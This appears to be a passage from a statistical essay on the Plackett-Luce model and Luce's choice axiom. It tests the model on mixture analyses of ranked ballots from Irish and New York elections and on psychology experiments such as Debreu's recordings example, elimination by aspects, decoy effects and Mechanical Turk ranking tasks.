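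Mollica and Tardella's ten-group mixture for all 15,449 ballots passed the overall checks but failed when they checked ballots of each length separately, because it assumes the same blend of groups at every length. They then fitted each length separately, and these fits passed, with one group for ballots with one name, two groups for two names, three for three names and seven for complete ballots.

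The two analyses divide the electorate into very different groups. Groups whose most likely ranking starts with C contain 30% of the voters in the pooled mixture and 55.6% in the separate fits. The pooled mixture also has two groups, with 16% of the voters, whose most likely ranking starts with B. No group in the separate fits favours B, who had the fewest first places at every length. Yet the worths averaged over groups, which reflect total support, are almost identical, with C at 0.259 in one analysis and 0.257 in the other.

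### Lower places that count for less

Voters may also fill the lower places with less care than the top ones. William Benter proposed a model that allows for this in 1994. He was working on horse races, where the Plackett-Luce model gives outsiders too small a chance of finishing near the front. Benter's model weakens the influence of the worths at later picks:

$$P(i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \dots \succ i_J) = \prod_{t=1}^{J} \frac{\alpha_{i_t}^{d_t}}{\alpha_{i_t}^{d_t} + \alpha_{i_{t+1}}^{d_t} + \dots + \alpha_{i_J}^{d_t}}.$$

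The damping value $d_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and $d_1$ is always 1. If every $d_t$ is 1, the model is the same as Plackett-Luce. If $d_t$ is 0, voters make pick $t$ at random. For example, if A, B and C have worths of 3, 2 and 1 and $d_2 = 0.5$, voters who put A first split between B and C in the ratio $\sqrt{2}$ to 1, or 59% to 41%, instead of the 2 to 1 ratio under Plackett-Luce.

Benter's model mildly violates Luce's axiom. At any one stage, the odds between two candidates don't depend on which others remain, but the odds change from one stage to the next. A clear advantage for Benter's model would therefore be evidence against the axiom, except that a mixture of different voters can produce the same pattern. For example, if half of A's supporters prefer B to C and the other half prefer C to B, their second choices look random even if each of them chose carefully.

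Gormley and Murphy (2007), in *Exploring Voting Blocs within the Irish Electorate*, fitted both models to Irish data, with and without dividing voters into groups. Irish voters rank as many candidates as they like. Officials eliminate the weakest candidates in turn and transfer their ballots to the next name, along with surplus votes from candidates who have more than they need to win. The data include eight polls from the 1997 presidential election, the last an exit poll of 2,498 voters.

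With a single group of voters, Benter's model fitted to the exit poll has damping values of 0.73 for the second pick, 0.18 for the third and 0 for the fourth. Taken at face value, these values mean that voters hardly cared about the order below second place. The poll encouraged people to rank every candidate, so some of the lower places may well be arbitrary. But once Gormley and Murphy allowed several groups, Benter's model scored only slightly better than the Plackett-Luce model on the exit poll, and the Plackett-Luce model scored better on six of the eight polls. Much of the apparent indifference seems to have come from pooling voters with different tastes, although a modest amount of real damping could go undetected in samples of this size.

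The Plackett-Luce mixture for the exit poll has four groups. The entries are worths, which are also each group's predicted shares of first places.

| Share of voters | Banotti | McAleese | Nally | Roche | Scallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 27% | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 36% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 14% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

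Mary McAleese, who won, and Mary Banotti each had a group of devoted supporters. The largest group liked them both, and the smallest leaned towards Rosemary Scallon, a conservative independent. A single group fitted best in the two September polls. Four groups fitted best in the final week, even in polls no larger than the earlier ones, which suggests that the groups formed during the campaign. Some of the fits also include a "noise" group with equal worths for all candidates, which held 40% of respondents in early October. This group collects anyone whose ranking doesn't match the other groups, so it improves the fit without describing a shared preference.

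### Fifteen blocs in Dublin West

The Dublin West constituency used electronic voting in the 2002 general election, so Gormley and Murphy could analyse all 29,988 valid ballots. Nine candidates stood for three seats. A mixture of Benter models with fifteen groups scored best on the Bayesian information criterion. The table shows the mixture's predicted first preferences, which are the candidates' worths averaged across the groups, weighted by group size.

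| Candidate | Party | First preferences | Plackett-Luce, one group | Benter, fifteen groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenihan | Fianna Fáil | 27% | 18% | 27% |
| Higgins | Socialist | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Burton | Labour | 13% | 16% | 13% |
| Terry | Fine Gael | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| McDonald | Sinn Féin | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Morrissey | Progressive Democrats | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| Doherty-Ryan | Fianna Fáil | 8% | 11% | 8% |
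| Bonnie | Green | 2% | 7% | 3% |
| Smyth | Christian Socialist | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The single-group model underestimates Lenihan's 8,086 first preferences by about 2,700 and nearly triples Bonnie's. Voters who passed over Lenihan at several picks lower his estimated worth, much as one bad race lowered Lewis Hamilton's. The estimate for McDonald, the Sinn Féin candidate, is also too low because, as Gormley and Murphy point out, voters tended to rank her first or not at all. Adding groups improves the fit, but damping alone barely helps. Benter's model with one group still gives Lenihan only 20% of first preferences.

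Many of the blocs follow party lines. Two of them, together making up 19% of voters, gave nearly all their support to the two Fianna Fáil candidates. One then turned strongly to the Progressive Democrats, Fianna Fáil's partner in government, while the other spread its later preferences more widely. Another bloc, with 7% of voters, divided its support mainly between Fine Gael and Labour, which had governed together and encouraged their supporters to transfer votes between the two parties. A bloc of 8% doesn't fit this pattern, because it backed Higgins and Lenihan about equally. Gormley and Murphy suspect that those voters lived in the same area.

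Some damping remains here after voters are divided into groups, unlike in most of the presidential polls. With one group, the estimates fall to 0.44 at the fourth pick and rise back to 0.94 at the sixth, a pattern that is hard to believe of any voter. With fifteen groups, they fall steadily from 1 at the second pick to 0.57 at the fifth and 0.15 at the eighth. Voters may have known less about nine parliamentary candidates than about five presidential candidates. The estimates for the late picks depend on a minority of voters, because the median voter ranked only three candidates.

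The true number of groups may not be fifteen. Gormley and Murphy also tried cross-validation, but the scores were always best for the largest number of groups they had fitted, and they dismissed this as overfitting. That explanation is odd, because overfitting would make cross-validation scores worse. Adding groups would keep improving the scores if the mixture were only approximating voters whose preferences don't fall into a few Plackett-Luce or Benter groups. Gormley and Murphy also wanted the chosen model to agree with political theory about Irish voting, which makes that agreement weaker confirmation of the model.

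### A million ballots in New York

The largest of these elections is New York City's Democratic mayoral primary of June 2025, in which Zohran Mamdani beat the former governor Andrew Cuomo. Voters could rank up to five of eleven declared candidates, and 1,071,081 voters ranked at least one. According to Pearce and colleagues, 22% of these voters ranked only one candidate and 47% ranked five.

The progressive candidates formed alliances and encouraged supporters to rank several members of the bloc and leave Cuomo off the ballot. Mamdani and the city comptroller, Brad Lander, each told voters to rank the other second. Mamdani appears on 59.7% of ballots, Lander on 59.0% and Cuomo on 45.7%. If voters decided independently whether to rank each candidate, Mamdani and Cuomo would appear together on about 27% of ballots, and Mamdani and Lander on about 35%. The actual figures are 10.5% and 46.9%.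 The psychologists' ballots also showed candidates grouped in pairs.

Pearce and colleagues fitted Plackett-Luce and Benter mixtures with one to six groups. They also fitted a model whose most likely ranking is the one that transferable voting produces, with the candidates in reverse order of elimination. This model gives each candidate a strength between 0 and 1. To score a ballot, the analyst strikes out the candidates in the order they were eliminated. Whenever the next candidate to be struck out is at the top of the remaining ballot, the ballot's probability shrinks in proportion to that candidate's strength. If Mamdani is first on a ballot, he stays at the top until the end, so the ballot is never penalized for any other candidate. All ballots of the same length with Mamdani first are therefore equally likely, whatever the order of the other names.

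That implies Mamdani's supporters spread their second places evenly over the ten other candidates. Lander received about 266,000 more of those second places than the model predicts. The model's prediction for Mamdani's first places is also off by about 60,000. It did worse on the Bayesian information criterion than the Plackett-Luce and Benter models with any number of groups, including one.

Benter mixtures score better than Plackett-Luce mixtures on the same criterion for every number of groups. With three groups, Benter's model has twelve extra parameters, which add a penalty of about 167 points to scores above ten million. In a sample this large, even a slight improvement in fit would outweigh that penalty, so Benter's better score doesn't show how much damping matters.

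The criterion kept improving as Pearce and colleagues added groups, but with little gain beyond two. A related criterion that penalises overlapping groups was best at four and nearly as good at three. They chose the three-group Benter mixture for closer study:

- A group with 40% of voters strongly favours Cuomo and has weak preferences among the rest.
- A group with 33% strongly favours Mamdani, followed by Lander, and keeps to this order with little damping.
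- A group with 27% divides its support more evenly between Mamdani and Lander, leaves some for Adrienne Adams, and is less strict about the order.

The mixture has 44 parameters for 64,471 possible ballots, and it does well on the checks that Pearce and colleagues used. The predicted second places among Mamdani's voters and the predicted counts for pairs of candidates are nearly identical to the observed ones. The largest error in first places is 3.8%, for Mamdani. He had at most 639,693 first places, the number of ballots he appeared on. He also had more than 176,898, because he had more first places than Cuomo, who was the only candidate named on that many ballots. The error is therefore between 6,700 and 24,000 votes. Chance would account for about 500 votes, so a formal test would reject the model, but an error of 3.8% is small enough for many purposes.

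These checks pool ballots of different lengths, which hid a failure in the psychologists' election and hides one here. The fitted mixture gives each candidate the same share of first places on ballots of every length. The share it gives Cuomo can't be much above 46%, because he appears on only 45.7% of ballots and the mixture's errors in first places are small. But about three quarters of the ballots that list one candidate list Cuomo. The mixture must therefore underpredict the number of ballots listing only Cuomo, the most common ballot in the election, by at least 60,000.

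### Different groups or a broken axiom

A mixture can fit well even when Luce's axiom has nothing to do with how people choose. Take the altered electorate of 60 voters, which broke all three of the restrictions that the model places on three items. Three Plackett-Luce groups reproduce it exactly:

| Group | Voters | Worths within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Put A first | 30 | A overwhelmingly large, B and C equal |
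| Put B first | 20 | B overwhelmingly large, A far above C |
| Put C first | 10 | C overwhelmingly large, B nine times A |

The same construction works for any set of rankings of three items, because each group can split its second places to match the ballots. It works even if all 60 voters think alike and share a habit that violates the axiom, in which case the groups only sort the ballots by first choice.

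With five candidates, a mixture of a few groups can't fit every pattern of rankings, so a good fit with few parameters is stronger evidence for it. A mixture of two groups of psychologists, with nine parameters, captures most of the improvement that seven groups achieve. The division is also plausible, because the candidates came from rival branches of the profession. But the ten-group mixture for all the ballots has 49 free parameters, as many as a model of successive choices that drops the axiom. A good fit with that many parameters is little reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

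The pair effects also have more than one possible explanation. A and C could share the top places because some members favoured their branch of psychology, or because picking A made any member keener on C. The contextual model represents the second explanation, and it also fitted Irish ballots better than a single Plackett-Luce model. A better test would use the psychologists' complete ballots to check whether the order of a voter's top picks helps predict the rest of the ballot. If it does, that would point to differences between voters. With five candidates, an unrestricted model of the rankings has 119 free parameters, and a model in which that order doesn't matter has 49, which leaves 70 restrictions to test.

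Groups may also arise because voters copy slates. In New York, 75,274 voters submitted the same five names in the same order: Mamdani, Lander, Adams, Myrie, Blake. Apart from ballots for Cuomo or Mamdani alone, no other ballot appeared more than 20,000 times, so any ranking that swapped two neighbours on this list was at most about a quarter as common. A single Plackett-Luce group could produce this pattern only if each candidate's worth were more than 3.7 times that of the next candidate on the list.

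If each worth is a hundred times the next, and the candidates left off the list have very little combined worth, about 95% of the group submits the exact list. The choices are then nearly certain, which leaves almost nothing to predict from the axiom, since it concerns the odds between options. People who copied a recommended list would look like people with very firm tastes. Pearce and colleagues' checks cover first places, second places and pairs, so they don't show whether the mixture reproduces the number of voters who submitted the full slate.

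Tactical voting could also make voters appear divided into camps, or exaggerate a mild split, if many of them ranked a strong rival last. This can't easily explain the Irish polls, where several groups still emerged even though respondents had little to gain from misreporting their preferences to an interviewer. It remains a possible explanation in the association's election and in New York, where some candidates openly asked voters to leave Cuomo off their ballots.

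The evidence that voters differ is strong in all three places, but the evidence that the Plackett-Luce model holds within each group is much weaker. Benter's model did better in Dublin West and New York even after the division into groups, so either the odds change for lower places or the groups still contain people with different tastes. Analysts could more easily tell which is true if they knew each voter's group from a source other than the ballot. Ordinary background traits may not be enough, since they did not improve Negahban and colleagues' predictions for an Irish poll. A psychologist's speciality would probably be more informative, but the data files from the 1980 election contain only the rankings.

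## Experiments on how people choose and rank

Experimenters can measure the effect of removing an option by randomly assigning people to menus with and without it. Ballots can't show this effect, because they don't record how people would have voted if one candidate had never stood. Random assignment gives the two groups the same tastes, apart from chance, so under Luce's choice axiom the odds between any two options on both menus should be the same in both groups.

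### Two recordings of one symphony

The economist Gérard Debreu made the best-known objection to the axiom in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. In his example, a listener picks a Debussy quartet over a recording of Beethoven's eighth symphony with probability 3/5. A second recording of the symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor, is then added. The listener is indifferent between the two Beethoven recordings and picks the Debussy over either one with probability 3/5, which is odds of 3 to 2. With all three on offer, the axiom therefore gives Debussy a probability of 3/(3 + 2 + 2) = 3/7, so the listener is now more likely to choose Beethoven. Most people would expect the second recording to take its share from the first and leave Debussy close to 3/5.

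Debreu anticipated the reply that the two recordings are really one alternative. He asked how far one could redefine the alternatives to fit the axiom before the axiom became a tautology.

Near-duplicates also cause trouble in rankings. Suppose 60 of 100 listeners prefer Debussy (D) to both Beethoven recordings (B1 and B2), the other 40 prefer both recordings to Debussy, and each group splits evenly over which conductor it prefers. The maximum likelihood estimates of worth are $\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 1.22, for Debussy and 1 for each Beethoven recording.

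| Ranking | Listeners | Expected under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| D, B1, B2 | 30 | 19 |
| D, B2, B1 | 30 | 19 |
| B1, D, B2 | 0 | 17 |
| B2, D, B1 | 0 | 17 |
| B1, B2, D | 20 | 14 |
| B2, B1, D | 20 | 14 |

The group ranking is sensible, with Debussy first and the two recordings tied. But the model predicts that 38 listeners put Debussy first, when 60 do, and that 34 put it in the middle, when nobody does.

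As in the electorate of 50 ABC and 50 CBA voters, nobody's preferences depend on which options are offered. A random utility model can describe these listeners if the utilities of the two Beethoven recordings are correlated. In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) proposed a practical way to fit such a model because they considered the axiom "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

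In what psychologists call the similarity effect, a new option takes more choices from the options it resembles than from the others. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published the first experimental evidence for this effect in 1963, from choices between gambles.

### Elimination by aspects

*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) proposes a choice process that produces the similarity effect within one person. It treats each option as a set of aspects, such as "is by Beethoven" or "has my favourite conductor". The person selects an aspect, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. The chance of selecting an aspect is proportional to its value. Aspects that all the remaining options share don't affect the choice because they eliminate nothing.

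In Debreu's example, let's say the Debussy has aspects worth 3 in total and each Beethoven recording has aspects worth 2. Some of that 2 comes from aspects the two recordings share, and the rest comes from aspects unique to each. When all three are on offer, the Debussy is chosen if the first aspect selected is one of its own. The probability of this is 3 divided by the total value of all the aspects, with shared aspects counted once.

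| Value shared by the two recordings, out of 2 | Probability of choosing Debussy from all three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.9 | 59% |

In every row, Debussy is chosen over either recording with probability 3/5, and each recording is chosen over the other with probability 1/2. An experimenter who tests only pairs therefore can't detect the overlap.

When options share no aspects, elimination by aspects gives Luce's formula. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that elimination by aspects follows from independent Gumbel-type noise on the utilities of aspects rather than of whole options, and that the Plackett-Luce model is a special case.

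Tversky tested the theory of elimination by aspects on judgments of the number of dots in a picture and on harder choices between gambles and between college applicants. According to Exploring Economics' *The quirks of human decisions*, the theory predicted the choices best in the harder tasks, but a more conventional rational model did better on the dots. That fits the theory, since pictures that differ in only one respect have few aspects that some share and others lack.

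### Options that help their rivals

In elimination by aspects, as in every random utility model, adding an option cannot raise another option's share of choices. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported violations of this rule in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*.

Researchers asked students to choose between products such as beers, cars and television sets, each described by two attributes. For example, the choice might be between an expensive beer of high quality and a cheap one of lower quality. The researchers would add a decoy, such as a beer no better than the cheap one but slightly more expensive. The cheap beer dominates the decoy, but the expensive beer doesn't because it costs more than the decoy. Hardly anyone wants the decoy, yet adding it tends to raise the share of people who choose the cheap beer, which is known as the attraction effect.

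An experiment published in 1992 offered people either $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% did, but 46% took the elegant pen. Luce's choice axiom predicts about 35%, and no random utility model allows more than 36%. The experiments in that series had between 100 and 220 participants each, so a ten-point difference between two groups is at most about one and a half standard errors. The evidence that adding a worse option makes people more likely to choose a similar, better one therefore depends on many such results.

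By 2014 other researchers questioned how general the attraction effect was. Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued in *The Limits of Attraction* that it may be confined to products described entirely by numbers. It typically failed to appear when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Yang and Lynn made 91 attempts to produce the effect and obtained 11 statistically reliable results. Chance would give two or three in the right direction, so the effect is probably real in some settings but far from dependable. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that people must notice that one option dominates another and not already have a strong preference, and that many of the failed attempts did not meet these conditions.

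Evidence for the attraction effect has remained mixed. Trueblood and colleagues (2013) found the effect when people judged which rectangle had the largest area, but Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling (2018) found the reverse in similar displays, where adding a dominated rectangle made people less likely to choose the one that dominated it. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) found no attraction effect when people chose between films.

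Even a strong attraction effect would be hard to find in rankings of a single list. Someone who ranks from the top picks the cheap beer before the decoy, so the decoy is present to influence every choice in which the cheap beer is available. The effect would cause errors when an analyst used worths fitted to one list to predict rankings of another list without the decoy.

### Noise in the lower places

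For the model to describe a whole ranking, the odds of choosing one item over another must also stay the same at every place in the ranking. Allison and Christakis call the model "exploded logit", a name from marketing research, in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* (1994).

In 1982, Randall Chapman and Richard Staelin proposed a check in which the analyst estimates the utilities from first choices, then adds second choices, third choices and so on, stopping when the new places give significantly different estimates. Jerry Hausman and Paul Ruud (1987) let the scale of the utilities vary by place, much as Benter's model does, and found that it was smaller for lower places. Moshe Ben-Akiva and colleagues (1992) also found that different places gave significantly different estimates, and that the estimates from lower places were less reliable.

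The obvious explanation for the decline is that people take less care over items they don't much like. Pooling people with different tastes can also produce it, as seems to have happened in the Irish polls. The shape of the noise can produce it too, even if everyone has the same tastes and takes equal care throughout.

Consider people who strike out the worst item first, with badnesses of 2, 3 and 6 for A, B and C. In the noisy-utility account, their noise has the same variance for every item. Yet a best-first analysis makes their second choices look much less decisive than their first:

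| Pair | Odds for first place | Odds for second place, once the third item is gone |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| A over C | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| B over C | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Each preference shrinks by more than half on a logarithmic scale. The noise has a short right tail and a long left tail, so a poor item seldom ranks first by chance, but a good item often ranks last by chance.

Normal noise has a milder effect. For three items of nearly equal appeal, the scale at the second pick is two-thirds of the scale at the first. A decline of that size is evidence against the Plackett-Luce model, but not of carelessness. Allison and Christakis, like Marden, expect normal noise to give much the same results as Gumbel noise. That may be true of the estimated utilities, but not of how the scale changes from one pick to the next.

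An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by asking half the participants to rank from the bottom up. If the extra noise comes from people tiring, it should move to the top places, which these participants would fill last. If the shape of the noise is responsible, the direction of ranking should make no difference.

### Best choices and worst choices

In best-worst scaling, a survey method that Jordan Louviere developed, people name the best and worst items in a list. If people use the same scale for both choices, an item's badness should be one divided by its worth. Guy Hawkins and colleagues (2014) found support for a single scale in *The Best of Times and the Worst of Times Are Interchangeable*.

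A single scale doesn't mean that Luce's formula describes rankings in both directions, which the reversal result rules out except when all the worths are equal. Suppose a person answers every question about three items by consulting a ranking, which may vary from one occasion to the next. The number of items below A is two when A is best, one when it is in the middle and zero when it is worst. Its average must equal the sum of A's two pairwise probabilities, so

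$$P(A \text{ best}) - P(A \text{ worst}) = P(A \succ B) + P(A \succ C) - 1.$$

Suppose three items have worths of 3, 2 and 1. Under Luce's formula, the first item beats the others in paired comparisons with probabilities 0.60 and 0.75, so the right-hand side is 0.60 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.35. If people choose the best item by Luce's formula and the worst by the same formula with inverted worths, they choose the first item as best with probability 1/2 and as worst with probability 2/11, so the left-hand side is 1/2 − 2/11, or about 0.32. The two sides differ, so these people can't be using the same distribution of rankings to answer all three kinds of question.

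The discrepancy is only three percentage points, so an experiment would need more than 3,000 answers to each question for the discrepancy to reach two standard errors. Smaller studies can therefore find that best and worst choices are compatible, whichever formula is right. The difference hardly matters for many practical purposes.

### Rankings with a right answer

Differences in taste complicate every test on sushi, jokes and elections. In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) avoided this problem by asking people to rank items that have a correct order. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, ten cents per ranking. Each worker took a short quiz on the instructions, then dragged four items from a randomly arranged grid into a line.

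In one task, the items were sliding puzzles with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three board, and workers ranked them by how few moves would solve them. The other task was to rank pictures by their number of dots. The researchers set four levels of difficulty for each task:

| Task | Four items in each set | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | $d$, $d+3$, $d+6$ and $d+9$ moves from the solution | $d$ = 5, 7, 9, 11 |
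| Dots | 200, $200+x$, $200+2x$ and $200+3x$ dots | $x$ = 9, 7, 5, 3 |

They made 40 sets at each level and collected about 20 rankings of each set, or 3,200 rankings per task.

In *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, Mao and colleagues fitted three models to these rankings. The normal model with a separate variance for each item came closest to the observed pairwise shares, as it had for sushi, although its variances were more equal than they were for sushi. Since the number of dots is not a matter of taste, the result seems to show that the Plackett-Luce model fails even when people's rankings differ only because of errors.

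With four items, the normal model has six free parameters to fit six pairwise shares, so a close match is nearly guaranteed and is only weak evidence for the model. Plackett-Luce has three free parameters for the same six shares. The sushi data were a much harder test of the normal model, which had 18 free parameters to fit 45 shares.

Mao and colleagues also pooled the 40 sets at each level. A puzzle ten moves from the solution may look easy in one set and hard in another, so pooling can make the model fit badly even if it fits every set. Suppose the worths of A, B and C are 4, 4 and 1 in half the sets and 4, 1 and 1 in the rest. In the pooled data, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 65% and A beats C 80%. The odds of A over B times the odds of B over C are about 3.4, but the odds of A over C are 4, so the product rule fails although the model holds in every set. PrefLib's *Mechanical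 Turk Dots*, the public copy of the dot rankings, also merges the sets at each level, so anyone checking this has to request the separate files.

The workers also differed in skill and effort, at least on the puzzles. Most compared the puzzles by eye, but some used pencil and paper, at least one built a physical puzzle, and a few wrote programs to find the exact answer. A mixture of careful and careless workers can break the axiom, as a mixture of tastes can. The dots are a cleaner test because workers reported no comparable differences in method.

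To compare voting rules, the researchers drew groups of ten workers and counted how often each rule failed to put the correct item first. In simulations with Mallows noise and with normal noise of equal variance, plurality had consistently made more mistakes than the other rules. With real workers, plurality never made the most mistakes, and the Borda count was consistently among the worst rules. The workers' first places were evidently more informative, relative to their lower places, than those models imply.

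This also counts against the Plackett-Luce model, although the simulations didn't include it. When the worths are nearly equal, an item's credit in the likelihood is 1 for being picked, minus $1/k$ for each stage at which it was one of $k$ items available. With four items, the credit is 0.75 for first place, 0.42 for second, −0.08 for third and −1.08 for last. The gap between third and last is three times the gap between first and second. If the model were right, ignoring everything below first place would be especially harmful.

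For the puzzles, the items themselves may be part of the reason. Workers ordered puzzles near the solution more reliably than puzzles far from it, so the top of the ranking was easier to get right. The dot pictures showed no such pattern at the easier levels, but at the hardest level workers ordered the middle pictures less reliably than those at either end.

### The same person twice

The dot and puzzle experiments yielded about 6,400 rankings from 1,300 people, or roughly five each, but by design no one saw the same set twice. The sushi and election data have one ranking per person. These data can't separate stable differences between people from noise within a person.

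The original 60 voters illustrate why. Their ballots fit the Plackett-Luce model perfectly, but could come either from 60 people who each have a fixed ranking or from 60 identical people who each draw a fresh ranking whenever someone asks. A second ballot would distinguish the two cases. Everyone with a fixed ranking would repeat their first ballot, while about 22% of the identical people would, which is also the chance that two different voters submit the same ranking.

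Two random respondents to the sushi survey disagree on somewhere between 15 and 20 of the 45 pairs, judging by how far the average respondent is from the best group ranking. Under the identical-people reading, everyone shares one set of worths and the rest is fresh noise, so a respondent who ranked the ten kinds again a month later would reverse just as many of their own preferences. That would be surprising for people who love or hate sea urchin. The reading also fits poorly with the Jester data, in which users' ratings of half the jokes helped to predict their ratings of the rest.

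Still, some of the noise in people's choices is real. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked people the same questions several times in a row and told them the questions were repeated, yet a large majority changed some of their answers. Researchers have studied repeated choices much more than repeated rankings of long lists.

People's repeated choices can also follow patterns that no set of worths allows. Under the Plackett-Luce model, someone who usually prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ must usually prefer $x$ to $z$. In 1969 Tversky gave a hypothetical exception, in which three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. An employer might choose the more intelligent applicant when the intelligence scores differ by more than one point, and the more experienced applicant otherwise. The employer then prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to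 the third, but the third to the first. Tversky found predictable cycles of this kind when he gave selected participants the same pairs many times.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober found that nearly all their participants' choices were compatible with rankings that vary but never contain a cycle. This supports random utility models in general but gives no particular support to Plackett-Luce, whose worths impose much tighter restrictions.

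### When the options are dissimilar

Luce defended the axiom partly as an ideal, and in 1977 called it "a canon of probabilistic rationality". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise by proving that the axiom holds exactly when a person chooses in two steps. The person first keeps the options that are best by some consistent preference, then picks one of them at random, with probabilities that stay in the same ratios when other options are removed. The theorem describes what consistency requires, and people may not choose that consistently.

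The defence of the axiom as a description of behaviour is more modest. Daniel McFadden, who built the standard economic model of choice on it, advised in 1974 that analysts use it only where people plausibly see the options as distinct and weigh them independently. The manual for the statistics software Stata gives an example. If commuters choose the car over walking by 2 to 1 and a new bus attracts a quarter of them, the axiom predicts that half will drive and a quarter will walk. This prediction is believable if the bus appeals equally to drivers and walkers, but wrong if most of its passengers used to walk.

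Allison and Christakis consider the model a reasonable approximation because alternative models are hard to compute or to identify from the data. They also argue that the axiom is no less plausible for rankings than for single choices, and that violations may be easier to detect in rankings. Computers have become much more powerful since 1994, so the first argument is somewhat weaker now.

The approximation gets worse as the options overlap more. In the elimination-by-aspects example, the axiom's error for Debussy was three percentage points when the Beethoven recordings shared a quarter of their value, and 16 points when they shared nearly all of it. The ten kinds of sushi include tuna, fatty tuna and a tuna roll, so arguing that the options are dissimilar is a weak defence of the model on those data.
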